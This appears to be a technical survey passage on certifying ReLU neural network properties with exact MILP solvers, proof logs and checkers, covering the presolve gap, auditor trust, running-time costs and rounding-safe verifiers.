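- *Weighted sum.* The solver multiplies earlier lines by fractions and adds them. To derive a "≥" inequality, it must give "≥" lines multipliers of at least zero and "≤" lines multipliers of at most zero. Equations can have any multiplier.
- *Rounding.* If all the variables in an inequality are whole numbers with whole-number coefficients, the left side is a whole number too. The solver may then round the right side up in a "≥" inequality and down in a "≤" inequality.
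- *Assumption.* The solver may assume any inequality, but every line that relies on it carries a note of the dependence.
- *Unsplitting.* Suppose that one line depends on the assumption aᵀx ≤ k and another on aᵀx ≥ k + 1, where k and the coefficients are whole numbers and only integer variables appear. One of the two assumptions must hold, so anything that follows from both lines is true without either.

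Another rule lets the solver use the objective value of a known solution as a bound, but a proof of infeasibility does not need this rule. The solver may also write down a weaker inequality than the one it derived, such as x ≥ 1 in place of x ≥ 2. An impossible inequality such as 0 ≥ 1 implies every other inequality.

A proof of infeasibility must end with an impossible inequality that depends on no assumptions, so the solver can make false assumptions along the way without invalidating the proof.

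*Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (Wood, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) defines these rules precisely, because the original specification describes some of them only informally.

### A complete proof for the two-neuron network

The two-neuron network outputs z₁ − z₂, where z₁ = ReLU(x) and z₂ = ReLU(x + 1/4). The claim is that this output is always below 1/8. The proof needs only five of the program's constraints, listed below as lines 1 to 5, with the negated claim as line 5.

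| Line | Inequality | Reason | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ − a₁ ≤ 0 | Given | – |
| 2 | z₁ − x + a₁ ≤ 1 | Given | – |
| 3 | z₂ ≥ 0 | Given | – |
| 4 | z₂ − x ≥ 1/4 | Given | – |
| 5 | z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1/8 | Given | – |
| 6 | a₁ ≤ 0 | Assumption: neuron 1 is inactive | 6 |
| 7 | 0 ≥ 1/8 | Line 5 + line 3 − line 1 − line 6 | 6 |
| 8 | a₁ ≥ 1 | Assumption: neuron 1 is active | 8 |
| 9 | 0 ≥ 3/8 | Line 5 + line 4 − line 2 + line 8 | 8 |
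| 10 | 0 ≥ 1/8 | Unsplit lines 7 and 9 on lines 6 and 8 | – |

Lines 7 and 9 are Farkas certificates for the two leaves of the tree. For line 7, the left sides add up to

(z₁ − z₂) + z₂ − (z₁ − a₁) − a₁ = 0,

and the right sides to 1/8 + 0 − 0 − 0 = 1/8. For line 9, the left sides give

(z₁ − z₂) + (z₂ − x) − (z₁ − x + a₁) + a₁ = 0,

and the right sides give 1/8 + 1/4 − 1 + 1 = 3/8. In both sums the "≥" lines have a multiplier of 1 and the "≤" lines have −1, as the rule requires.

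Line 10 holds because a₁ is an integer and must be either at most 0 or at least 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction. The last line depends on no assumptions, so the program is infeasible and the claim is true. If the INT section did not list a₁, the two assumptions would not cover values such as 1/2, and the checker would have to reject line 10.

Rounding gives a shorter proof. The learned inequality from the previous section, a₁ ≤ 5/8, comes from subtracting lines 4 and 5 from line 2. It rounds to a₁ ≤ 0, and using that in place of line 6 gives 0 ≥ 1/8 without any assumption.

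In a larger tree, a leaf depends on one assumption for each branching decision above it. Each unsplitting step merges two sibling nodes and removes one assumption, until the root depends on none.

The case split can also prove cutting planes. An earlier section used the neuron y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), with both inputs between 0 and 1, and the inequality y ≤ 0.5x₂. If the neuron is inactive, y ≤ 0 ≤ 0.5x₂. If it is active, y ≤ x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 ≤ x₂ − 0.5 ≤ 0.5x₂. Both cases give the same inequality, so an unsplit step in the log can combine them. Users who add such inequalities to a program can prove them this way, so an auditor doesn't have to accept them as given.

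### Writing and checking a log

A run that produces a checked proof has these steps:

1. Turn on exact mode and logging as described earlier, and turn presolve off by setting `presolving/maxrounds` to 0, for reasons given below.
2. Solve the problem. SCIP writes the log as it goes.
3. Complete the log with `viprcomp` if SCIP was allowed to generate cuts, which it is by default.
4. If the file is very large, shrink it with `viprttn`.
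5. Compare the problem and the claim in the finished file with the program that describes the network.
6. Run a checker: `viprchk`, which is written in C++, or the formally verified checker built with CakeML.

Step 3 is easy to overlook, but according to SCIP's documentation, the log is incomplete whenever cuts are enabled. `viprcomp` adds the exact terms that account for the directed rounding in each cut. In the earlier example, an exact proof of the loosened constraint 0.333x + y ≤ 1 + 1/3000 must add 1/3000 times the limit −x ≤ 1 to the original x/3 + y ≤ 1. SCIP leaves such terms out during the search, which avoids calculating them in fractions.

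Nobody has to trust `viprcomp` or `viprttn`, because the checker tests the file they produce. They could still alter the statement of the problem by mistake, so the comparison in step 5 should come after they have run.

Checking usually takes less time than solving. Cheung and colleagues added logging to an earlier exact version of SCIP and tested it on the 57 easy and 50 numerically difficult problems that later studies reused. On the 39 easy problems that it solved both with and without logging, the average times were 48 seconds for solving with logging, 3.6 seconds for shrinking the log, and 11.5 seconds for checking it. Hojny and colleagues report that in SCIP 10 the extra time for writing and checking a log does not exceed the solving time.

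File size can be a bigger problem. The logs for those 39 problems averaged 77 MB, or 34 MB after `viprttn` had removed unnecessary lines and 10 MB after compression. But on 17 of the 107 problems, the log reached the 10 GB limit before SCIP had finished. Much of a log can be redundant, since SCIP recorded a bound for every node it visited, including those it later split. In the most extreme case, `viprttn` reduced a log from 10 GB to 8 kB, because the bound at the root was already good enough and the rest of the search was needed only to find a solution.

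### Choosing a checker

A checker is a small program, but it can still have bugs. Wood and colleagues wrote two false logs that exposed weaknesses in `viprchk`. The first is for maximising x₁ + x₂ when both variables are 0 or 1. The correct maximum is 2, but the log uses the solution (0, 1), which has a value of 1, to justify the inequality x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. `viprchk` accepted the log, even though a solution with a value of 1 shows only that the maximum is at least 1. If x₁ + x₂ were the output of a network and the property were that it never exceeds 1, this log would have certified a false property.

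The second log is for a problem with no solutions. Its claimed upper bound is 0, but it contains no derivation, and `viprchk` printed a message that it had successfully checked a solution. A user should therefore confirm that the checker's message refers to the claim they need verified.

Wood and colleagues also criticise a feature meant to save memory. Each derived line can include the number of the last line that uses it, so that `viprchk` can delete it after that point. The checker then relies on information from the solver it is checking, and a wrong number can make it reject a correct proof.

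According to Wood and colleagues, an established solver is unlikely to produce logs like their two examples. Such logs matter more when they come from a supplier who benefits from passing. Wood and colleagues instead convert the log into one large logical formula that is true exactly when the log is valid, then evaluate the formula with a general-purpose logic solver. They proved this equivalence with Why3, a tool for machine-checked proofs, using about 130 lemmas. The proof covers only the formula's definition, so a user still has to trust the program that reads the log and writes the formula.

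Hojny and colleagues describe the CakeML checker as more rigorous than the C++ one. Its developers proved it correct in HOL4, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. CakeML is a programming language whose verified compiler can turn functions defined in HOL4 into an executable program that behaves the same way. The proof may not cover every part of such a checker. *A Verified Certificate Checker for Finite-Precision Error Bounds in Coq and HOL4* (2017) describes another checker built with CakeML, for a different kind of certificate, and the part of that checker that reads the input file remained unverified.

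`viprchk` is a reasonable first test for a proof of infeasibility from a trusted run. The verified checker is the better choice when the log comes from someone else, and running both takes little effort.

### The gap left by presolve

SCIP starts its log after presolve, so the file states the simplified problem. Hojny and colleagues confirm that the format cannot currently certify the simplification. A valid log therefore proves only that the simplified problem is infeasible. If a bug in presolve has removed a counterexample, the checker still accepts the log even though the original problem is feasible and the property is false.

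The gap affects only verdicts that the property holds, because a counterexample can be checked directly. SCIP writes a second file that lets a checker test the final solution against the original constraints, and anyone can evaluate the network on the counterexample.

A separate method certifies presolve, but it does not apply to ReLU networks. *Certifying MIP-based Presolve Reductions for 0-1 Integer Linear Programs* (2024) describes how to log the simplifications for VeriPB, a proof checker for problems in which every variable is 0 or 1 and all the data are integers. The method does not allow continuous variables, so it cannot handle a network's inputs and neuron outputs, even though multiplying the constraints by a large power of two could turn the weights into integers.

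Presolve is harder to certify than the rest of the search because some of its steps remove valid solutions. In the 2024 paper's terms, primal reductions keep every solution, while dual reductions may discard solutions as long as at least one optimal solution survives. A program that only searches for a counterexample has no objective, so every solution is optimal and a dual reduction might remove most of them. The verdict is still correct if one remains, but the constraints do not imply the reduction, so VIPR's rules for combining and rounding inequalities cannot justify it.

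The simplest remedy is to turn presolve off for the run that produces the log. A user can solve the problem with presolve on, which may be faster, and repeat the run without it only if the property appears to hold. The problem stated in the log should then match the user's own, apart from differences of form such as the order of the constraints or a change from maximising to minimising. A short script that reads the numbers in both files as fractions can confirm this.

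Turning presolve off may slow the search considerably. The user can recover some of the speed by making the most useful simplifications before SCIP reads the program, and proving each one. For ReLU networks, these are mainly tighter limits on the neurons' inputs and the removal of binary variables from stable neurons. Gokavarapu gives the example of a neuron with input s = −2x − 1/5, where x is between 0 and 1. Adding 2 times the constraint −x ≤ 0 to s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5, so the neuron is always inactive. The multipliers 2 and 1 are sufficient proof of this bound.

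If the problem is too hard to solve without presolve, the user can divide the input region into smaller parts and produce a log for each. Otherwise, the only option is to keep presolve on and state that the result relies on it.

### Certificates designed for ReLU networks

VIPR was made for mixed integer programs in general, and its case splits apply only to integer variables. Some verifiers divide the input region, for example at x = 1/2, and VIPR cannot directly record such a proof. Gokavarapu proposed certificates specifically for ReLU networks in two 2025 papers.

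The first is the paper on proof-carrying verification cited above. Besides the earlier rule for proving a bound, it defines an exact check for Farkas certificates and proves that both checks are sound. It also describes how to store certificates compactly, for example by multiplying out the denominators and dividing by any common factor.

The second, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), combines such certificates into a proof for a whole tree. The verifier may split on a neuron's phase or divide the input region, and each leaf needs its own certificate. If the leaves cover the whole region and every certificate is valid, the property holds. A merge rule also combines bounds from two branches. If an output is at most β₁ in one branch and β₂ in the other, it is at most max(β₁, β₂) in their parent.

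The paper applies the merge rule to the output y = ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1/2 − x), with x between 0 and 1. For x up to 1/2, the first neuron is inactive and y = x − 1/2, which is at most 0. For larger x, the second neuron is inactive and y = 2x − 1, which is at most 1. The output is therefore at most 1 over the whole region.

The same example also shows that a certificate can easily prove less than it appears to. Before splitting the region, Gokavarapu gives a Farkas certificate that y cannot reach 1.1. This avoids the strict inequality y > 1 but does not rule out values such as y = 1.05. Certifying the upper bound y ≤ 1 directly, as the merge does, proves the property itself.

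Neither paper reports experiments. The first contains only small examples worked by hand. The second recommends benchmarks and measurements for a future evaluation, but it uses no data sets and comes with no software. The underlying mathematics is standard and the checks are simple, but there is no evidence yet on how large the certificates would be for realistic networks. There is also a practical difficulty that the algebraic checks do not address. They show that a conclusion follows from a list of inequalities, and someone must separately show that every inequality in the list is true of the network. (Marabou, a verifier discussed later, produces proofs of its own in working software.)

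### What an auditor still has to trust

If the log is complete, the checker accepts it and presolve was turned off, an auditor does not have to trust SCIP, its LP solvers, its cuts or its branching decisions. The auditor still has to examine several other parts of the argument.

- The translation from the network to the program. The log treats every constraint in its problem section as given. In the two-neuron proof, lines 1 and 2 contain the limits 1 and −1 on the first neuron's input, and nothing in the log shows that these limits are valid. If line 1 wrongly used a limit of 0.4 and read z₁ − 0.4a₁ ≤ 0, the checker would accept a similar proof just as readily.
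- The property. The auditor has to confirm that the program covers the intended input region and contains the correct negated claim, including every rival label.
- The claim in the log. A valid log may prove only a weak bound. If the property is that an output is at most 5, a log showing that the maximum lies between 4 and 6 is valid but does not settle the question.
- The match between the log and the program. Someone has to compare the two, and accept presolve on trust if it was on.
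- The checker and everything it runs on. This includes the code that reads the file, the library for arithmetic with fractions, the compiler and the hardware. A formally verified checker shortens this list but still depends on a correct definition of a valid log.
- The deployed network. The proof applies to the real-arithmetic network, and the running program may behave differently.

The translation deserves the most effort because it is usually custom code that few people have tested. The safest approach is for the auditor to write a second translation independently, starting from the network's weight file, and compare the two programs constraint by constraint. Every limit on a neuron's input should come with multipliers that prove it or a calculation the auditor can repeat using directed rounding.

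A quick test can catch many mistakes before that. The auditor picks an input from the permitted region, evaluates the network using fractions, sets each binary variable according to the neuron's phase, and checks that the values satisfy every constraint except the negated claim. If any constraint fails, the program excludes a real run of the network, and its certificate doesn't prove the claim about the network. Repeating the test for many inputs, especially at the corners of the region, where neurons often reach their extreme values, would probably expose a gross error such as the limit of 0.4. The limits still need proofs because the test would rarely expose one that is too tight by only 2⁻⁵³.

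## What exactness costs in running time

On general optimisation problems, SCIP's exact mode takes about ten times as long as its ordinary floating-point mode. Part of this slowdown comes from exactness itself, and part from the exact mode still lacking some techniques. The slowdown for a neural network could be larger or smaller.

### Exact and floating-point SCIP compared

Hojny and colleagues tested SCIP 10 on the benchmark set of MIPLIB 2017, a public library of mixed integer programs. They limited each run to two hours and ran each problem with three different random seeds, because small arbitrary choices can change a solver's running time considerably. They compared exact mode with SCIP's default floating-point mode and with a reduced floating-point mode that had every feature exact mode lacks switched off.

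| | Exact | Floating point, same features | Floating point, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs solved, out of the 350 that at least one setting solved | 161 | 235 | 342 |
| Average time on the 153 runs that all three solved | 798 s | 223 s | 118 s |
| Average number of nodes on those 153 runs | 8,463 | 3,322 | 1,273 |

The averages are shifted geometric means, which keep a few very long runs from dominating the result. For the times, this means adding one second to each, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting one second from the result.

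On the 153 runs that all three settings solved, exact mode took 3.6 times as long as the reduced mode and 6.8 times as long as the default mode. The factor of 3.6 is the slowdown due to exactness, since exact and reduced mode use the same techniques. The factor of 6.8 also includes the slowdown from features that exact mode lacks, such as most families of cutting planes and much of SCIP's own presolve. Developers can reduce this additional slowdown by making more techniques safe.

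Exact mode finished all 153 of these runs, so they probably understate its slowdown. Over all 350 runs, exact mode took 10.8 times as long as the default mode. This is probably still too low, because exact mode failed to finish 189 of the runs and each unfinished run counts as two hours at most. Hojny and colleagues put the slowdown at three to four times when both modes use the same features and around ten times against the default, but warn that it can be vastly greater or smaller on a particular problem.

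Exact mode is slower mostly because it searches larger trees. It explored about 2.5 times as many nodes as the reduced mode, and dividing the average times by the average node counts suggests that each node took about 1.4 times as long. Hojny and colleagues give several reasons for the larger trees. Exact mode cannot fix variables based on the floating-point trial solves it uses for branching, it has more trouble finding exactly feasible solutions, and it must completely close the gap between the best solution and the dual bound.

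The last two reasons should matter less in verification, because the program for a true property has no solutions to find and no gap to close.

### How the cost has changed since 2013

Cook and colleagues made the first broad measurements with their hybrid solver in 2013, on 57 problems selected as easy for floating-point branch and bound. On the 37 problems that every setting solved, solving each relaxation exactly took 551 seconds on average, compared with 59 seconds in floating point. Computing a safe bound at each node with the fastest method that worked there reduced the exact time to about 91 seconds. With a better branching rule, the exact solver was only 2.2 times slower than the floating-point one.

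That ratio looks better than SCIP 10's, but the floating-point solver in the comparison had no cutting planes, presolve or heuristics. Cook and colleagues acknowledged that their exact solver could not compete with the full version of SCIP.

Their results for individual problems can differ greatly from the average. On a problem called acc-2, the floating-point solver took 41.7 seconds and the exact solver took 41.8. On dano3_5, the floating-point solver took 216 seconds and the exact solver took 2,331, although their search trees were almost the same size. The floating-point solver finished markshare1_1 in 158 seconds, while the exact solver was still running after 24 hours. Many of the nearly whole-number solutions that the floating-point solver accepted on this problem had no exact counterpart, so the exact solver had to keep branching.

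Eifler and Gleixner's 2021 revision solved 47 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems within two hours, compared with 17 for the 2013 code. On the 49 problems that at least one version solved, the revision was 6.6 times as fast on average. In their tests without presolve and heuristics, most of the improvement came from a faster exact LP solver and from using project and shift on larger problems.

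Two further techniques followed, and each helped a floating-point solver more than the exact one:

| Technique | Time saved in exact SCIP | Time saved in floating-point SCIP |
|---|---|---|
| Gomory cuts (2023) | 26.8% | 35.1% |
| Propagation and learned constraints (2024) | 23.4% | 44.5% |

Directed rounding weakens each inequality slightly. Eifler and Gleixner suspect that this would matter little in a solver with tolerances, but with zero tolerance even a slightly weaker cut may fail to close a node. *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* makes a similar point about infeasible nodes, and adds that the floating-point solver may sometimes close these nodes wrongly. If this pattern continues, new features will speed up exact mode but may widen the gap between it and a floating-point solver with the same features.

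### The added cost of a checked proof

The comparisons above leave out the time needed to write and check a proof log. Eifler and Gleixner measured this in 2023 on 49 problems that exact SCIP could solve within two hours. Writing the log raised the average solving time from 622 to 914 seconds. Completing the log took another 26 seconds and checking it took 40, so the whole process took 57.7% longer than solving alone. One problem, mas74, took almost eight hours, and the rest finished within three.

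In the 2021 tests, logging and checking added 103.9% to the running time on the easy problems and 52.6% on the numerically difficult ones. The increase was larger on the easy problems because the solver used bound shift more often on them. Bound shift is fast partly because it calculates only a bound, but the log also needs the multipliers that prove the bound. Bound shift suits ReLU programs, so their overhead may well be closer to 103.9%.

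A log that covers the original problem also requires turning presolve off, which can slow the solver more than the logging does. In the 2021 tests, the average time on the easy problems was 42.1 seconds without presolve and 25.5 seconds with it. On the difficult problems, it was 216.6 seconds without presolve and 58.7 seconds with it. Combined with the logging overhead, these ratios suggest that a complete checked proof takes between three and six times as long as an exact run with presolve and no log. The estimate is rough because the measurements cover slightly different sets of problems.

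### How exact numbers grow

Rational arithmetic gets slower as the fractions get longer, and solving equations quickly makes the fractions longer. The equations 3x + 7y = 1 and 8x + 5y = 2 have single-digit coefficients, but their solution is x = 9/41 and y = 2/41. The denominator 41 is the absolute value of the determinant of the coefficients, 3 × 5 − 7 × 8 = −41. By Cramer's rule, every value in the solution of n equations is a ratio of two n × n determinants, so the size of these determinants limits the length of the fractions.

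Hadamard's inequality says that a determinant is never larger than the product of the lengths of its rows, where a row's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If every entry is a whole number with at most b binary digits (bits), each row has a length of at most 2ᵇ√n. The determinant therefore has at most about

bn + (n/2)·log₂ n

bits. The simplex method's basis gives a system of this kind. A weight in the 32-bit format has 24 significant bits, so consider a dense basis of 100 rows with 24-bit whole numbers as entries. The limit is 2,400 + 332, or about 2,700 bits. Random entries of that size typically come close to it, at around 2,600.

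A 2,700-bit number has more than 800 decimal digits and fills 43 machine words of 64 bits. Multiplying two such numbers by the schoolbook method takes about 1,800 single-word multiplications, whereas multiplying two double-precision numbers takes one.

Weights of very different sizes make this worse. Turning the weights 0.5 and 0.0005 into whole numbers requires multiplying both by the same power of two, and the larger one then needs 34 bits instead of 24. With 34-bit entries, the limit for 100 rows rises to about 3,700 bits.

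The big-M encoding adds a source of long fractions of its own. When the relaxation places a neuron on the upper edge of its triangle, the neuron's output is

z = u(s − l)/(u − l),

so u − l enters the denominator. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and their common denominator can be the product of all the differences. With 100 neurons and limits stored in double precision, this product could have around 5,300 bits. Rounding each limit outwards to a multiple of 1/256 would keep it below about 1,000 bits, provided that no neuron's range is wider than 4. The slightly looser limits would cost little by comparison.

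Long fractions affect running time only when the solver has to solve a relaxation exactly. In Eifler and Gleixner's 2021 tests, the revised solver did this about once every 17 nodes on the easy problems and spent 4.4% of its solving time on it. On the difficult problems, it did this about once every four nodes, which took 40.1% of its time.

SoPlex uses iterative refinement, which postpones most of the arithmetic on long numbers but doesn't avoid the growth in their length. Identifying a fraction whose denominator has 2,700 bits takes roughly 5,400 correct bits. Each round in double precision adds at most about 50, so the worst case needs more than 100 rounds.

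There is some direct evidence that long coefficients slow down exact solving. When Eifler and Gleixner added cuts with unrestricted coefficients in 2023, the average time spent on exact LPs rose from 7.1 to 18.7 seconds, and on some problems these LPs became the main bottleneck. Limiting the denominators to 2¹⁷ brought the average down to 11.1 seconds and let SCIP solve the problem in six more runs. But *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis* reports that a similar restriction on the bounds SCIP derives for continuous variables during the search did not save any time.

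### What carries over to ReLU networks

When Jia and Rinard published their attack, they observed that exact MILP solvers had limited performance and that nobody had applied them to neural network verification. A limited search of preprints from June 2024 onwards found no study that had, although earlier or less visible work may exist. Every estimate below for ReLU networks is therefore an inference.

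Some features of these programs favour exact solving. Every variable has finite limits, so bound shift always gives a finite bound. In Cook and colleagues' tests, where bound shift was applicable, runs that relied on it usually took at most twice as long as floating-point runs. Many nodes in the proof of a clearly robust network should also close by a wide margin, as in the two-neuron example, so a slightly weaker bound would still close them.

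Other features are less favourable. In a fully connected layer, each neuron's equation contains every neuron of the previous layer, so the rows are dense. The weights can range over several orders of magnitude. The relaxations are often loose, which leads to large search trees, so any extra time per node adds up. There also tend to be many binary variables, and exact mode cannot use its trial solves to fix any of them.

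An exact solver would probably take longest on properties that barely hold, just as Gurobi slowed down near the boundary of robustness in Jia and Rinard's attack. The exact solver's safe bounds would also fail more often there, so it would have to solve more relaxations in rational arithmetic. Floating-point verdicts are also least reliable in these cases.

Tjeng and colleagues' verifier took 3.52 seconds per image on their main digit classifier, so a tenfold slowdown would mean about 35 seconds per image, or roughly four days for 10,000 images on one machine. A complete log without presolve might raise this to two or three minutes per image. Gurobi took 537 seconds on average for Xu and colleagues' network with five layers of 50 neurons, so a tenfold slowdown would mean about an hour and a half per property. These estimates assume that SCIP and Gurobi are equally fast in floating point.

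A direct test should not be hard to set up. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes a modified version of Marabou that writes each verification task to an MPS file so that SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver, can read it. SCIP's exact mode reads the same format, though the user would first have to check the coefficients and limits as described earlier.

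### MILP solvers and specialised verifiers

Exact solvers build on mixed integer linear programming, which is already slow by the standards of neural network verification. The developers of α,β-CROWN, the 2026 competition winner, reserve it for smaller networks. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* attributes the strength of modern verifiers to substantial engineering, including branching rules designed for networks, tight relaxations and parallel solving.

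A specialised verifier can search the same tree without binary variables. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) proves that setting an unstable neuron's binary variable to 0 in the LP relaxation has the same effect as lowering the upper limit on that neuron's input to zero in the triangle relaxation. The verifier can therefore split on a neuron by changing a limit on its input and recalculating the bounds by propagation. It can do this for many nodes at once on a graphics processor, whereas a MILP solver normally solves a linear program for each node.

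How much slower MILP is depends on the problem, and on small problems it can be faster. *FocusBranch* (2026) verifies networks against an attacker who may change a few pixels by any amount. When its search reaches a part it cannot split further, it passes that part to the MILP solver Gurobi. In a test with three changed pixels on the smallest network in the benchmark, replacing Gurobi with α,β-CROWN made the verifier ten times slower on average.

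An exact solver is probably practical only for small networks or for the few hard subproblems that a faster method leaves open.

### Ways to save time

Reducing the number of unstable neurons is likely to save the most time. If each extra unstable neuron doubled the work, removing three or four would offset a tenfold slowdown, but in real networks each one adds much less. Between two of Tjeng and colleagues' digit classifiers with the same architecture, a tenfold increase in time corresponds to roughly 270 more unstable neurons per image.

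Tighter limits are the main way to make neurons stable, and an exact proof can compute them in stages, as MIPVerify does. According to *No Soundness in the Real World*, MIPVerify already rounds its intervals outwards, so the limits from its interval stage are safe against rounding errors. The later stages, which solve linear and mixed integer programs with Gurobi, need a safe bound for each limit. Bound shift's correction takes little computation, so it should add little to the time the linear programs take. It makes sense to focus the tightening on neurons with one limit close to zero, where a small improvement can settle the phase and remove a binary variable.

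A user can also require only some of the binary variables to be whole numbers. Gokavarapu proves that if the program is infeasible with exact constraints on some of the unstable neurons and relaxed constraints on the rest, the full program is also infeasible. A user can start with the neurons that seem to matter most and add others only if the solver finds a solution. In the two-neuron example, treating only the first neuron exactly was enough. A solution of the partly relaxed program may not be a counterexample, so the user still has to evaluate the network on it.

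The exact solver also runs faster if it only has to determine whether any input has a margin of zero or less, rather than find the exact minimum, because it can discard each part of the tree as soon as the bound there is positive. Running a floating-point solver or a standard attack first takes little time and often finds a counterexample, which makes the exact run unnecessary.

Splitting the input region can also make neurons stable, because the limits are tighter on a smaller region. In the two-neuron example, x lies between −1 and 1, and the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1/4). If x is at most 0, the first neuron is inactive and the output cannot be positive. If x is at least 0, both neurons are active and the output is exactly −1/4. Neither half needs a binary variable, and separate machines could solve the two halves, each producing its own log.

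The parts must cover the whole region, so neighbouring parts should store their shared boundary as the same exact fraction. If rounding leaves even a tiny gap, the proof doesn't cover the inputs in it. Splitting works best for networks with few inputs, such as a controller that reads a handful of sensors. Halving the range of every pixel in a 784-pixel image would create 2⁷⁸⁴ parts, so a user can split only a few pixels, which would hardly change the limits on most neurons.

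## Cheaper ways to a sound verdict

When an exact solve takes too much computation, lighter methods either run a floating-point verifier and guard against its errors afterwards, or control the rounding from the start. Like exact solving, they apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic.

### A floating-point solver with a safety margin

The fastest option is to run an ordinary solver but require the property to hold by more than a small tolerance δ, such as 0.01. The user searches for inputs with a margin of at most δ instead of at most 0. If the solver reports that none exist, the user concludes that the true margin is above zero everywhere. This adds little or no running time, but the user can no longer certify a property whose smallest margin lies between 0 and δ.

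The conclusion follows only if the solver's error is smaller than δ, and ordinary solvers have no proven limit on their error. Their tolerances roughly indicate its size. With 5,000 variables, each with a range of 10, Gurobi's default optimality tolerance of 10⁻⁶ per unit could add up to an error of 0.05, five times the safety margin in the example.

Observed errors are usually much smaller. Tsao and Talbot compared one of Gurobi's solutions with intervals from IBEX, a solver that rounds rigorously, on a problem containing sines and cosines. Three of the six values lay outside the intervals, by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. But typical errors are a poor guide to the worst case, as the huge constraint violations on the rescaled pilotnov problem show.

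Some errors also don't depend on the size of the margin. If the solver wrongly marks part of the search tree as infeasible, it misses every counterexample there, however badly those inputs violate the property. In the network that Zombori and colleagues built, the solver computed a score of 0 where the true score was 1, so a safety margin of 0.01 would not have helped. A supplier can also multiply all the final scores by 1,000, which turns a margin of 0.00001 into 0.01 without changing any labels.

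A safety margin becomes a proof once the error of the specific run is bounded. Safe bounding does this for a single LP relaxation, and doing it at every leaf of the search tree proves the whole property.

### Checking each leaf in fractions

A fast verifier can search the tree in floating point and leave the proof to a separate program. For each leaf, it has to save the branching decisions above the leaf and the multipliers that closed it. The checker then does the following:

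1. It reads the network's weights as fractions and rebuilds the constraints of each leaf.
2. It calculates the safe bound from the saved multipliers, also in fractions.
3. It confirms that the bound rules out a counterexample in that leaf.
4. It confirms that the leaves together cover every case.

If every check succeeds, the property holds, however the verifier chose its splits and multipliers.

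The checker needs only additions, multiplications and comparisons, so its numbers stay fairly short. A weight has 24 significant bits and a double-precision multiplier has 53, so their product has at most 77. Sums can be longer, but they should stay far below the 2,700 bits that an exact LP solution can require. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, five hidden layers of 50 neurons and ten outputs has about 50,000 weights, so checking a leaf takes on the order of 50,000 multiplications, which should take well under a second. A million leaves could still take many hours, but they can be checked in parallel on separate machines.

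The method also works with verifiers that propagate bounds instead of solving linear programs. For an unstable neuron with input s and output z, the verifier can use the lower bound z ≥ αs, with a slope α between 0 and 1. Multiplying z ≥ s by α and z ≥ 0 by 1 − α, then adding the results, gives this inequality, so the slope determines the multipliers. In the two-neuron example, α = 1/2 gives z₂ ≥ x/2 + 1/8, the inequality behind the relaxation's bound of 3/8. The checker can repeat the calculation in fractions with the same slopes.

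The main difficulty is proving the limits on the neurons' inputs. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN optimises these limits together with the final bound and adds cutting planes. Every limit and cut that a leaf relies on needs its own proof. A checker can avoid this work by using only limits that hold over the whole input region, but its bounds will be weaker and some leaves will fail the check.

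If a leaf fails, the property may still hold, and the user can split the leaf further or pass it to an exact solver. In Hoen and Gleixner's tests on general optimisation problems, a fast rounding-safe check confirmed the great majority of leaf decisions. If networks behave similarly, only a small share of the leaves would need exact solving.

Gokavarapu describes a way to reuse certificates. A leaf may lie below twenty branching decisions while its certificate gives non-zero multipliers to only three. If the certificate's other constraints hold throughout the tree, those three decisions can never hold together, so the checker can close every leaf below all three without further arithmetic.

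### Rounding outwards from the start

Some verifiers use directed rounding throughout, so every interval they compute contains the true value. If such a program has no bugs, its certificates hold in real arithmetic without a later check.

JET, which Tsao and Talbot presented in 2026, is a solver of this kind that can run on graphics processors. It stores an interval for each neuron and treats the ReLU as a maximum, so it needs no binary variables. It propagates the intervals forwards from the input and backwards from the negated property until it makes no more progress, then halves the widest input interval and continues with each half. It returns "unknown" if it finds no counterexample and some boxes remain undecided at a width of 10⁻⁶.

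Backward propagation can rule out a counterexample without any splits. In the two-neuron network, a counterexample must satisfy z₁ − z₂ ≥ 1/8, where z₁ = ReLU(x), z₂ = ReLU(x + 1/4) and x is at most 1. Since z₂ is at least 0, z₁ must be at least 1/8, and so must x. This makes z₂ at least 3/8, which raises the lower limit on z₁ to 1/2. Each further round adds 3/8, so the limit rises to 7/8 and then to 5/4. But z₁ cannot exceed 1, so there is no counterexample.

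Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine instances of SAT ReLU, a benchmark made from logic puzzles with known answers. A counterexample in this benchmark must have every input exactly equal to 0 or 1, because any other value makes a second output positive, which the specification forbids. The counterexamples are therefore isolated points, and a tiny rounding error can make a verifier miss them.

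To test the solving methods themselves, they turned off the attack algorithms that some verifiers run first. Each run had a five-minute limit.

| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | False certifications | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 2 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU with directed rounding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
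| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 0 | 2 | 0 | 7 |

α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where its attacks were on. An attack that finds the counterexample first hides the rounding problem, but it offers no protection when it fails.

JET made no errors, but it proved no properties and solved only two of the three smallest instances. Tsao and Talbot give verdicts and timeouts but no running times, so the test shows little about JET's speed. They name two bottlenecks. JET breaks every constraint into pieces with three variables, so a neuron with 100 inputs becomes roughly 200 constraints. Its intervals also don't capture how neurons depend on each other, which makes the bounds loose.

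PyRAT, developed mainly at the French research institute CEA-List, uses zonotopes, shapes that keep track of some of these dependencies. Its directed rounding is slow because the processor has to keep switching rounding modes, as Tsao and Talbot explain. The GPU version avoids this slowdown but is not sound, and it produced two false certifications in the test.

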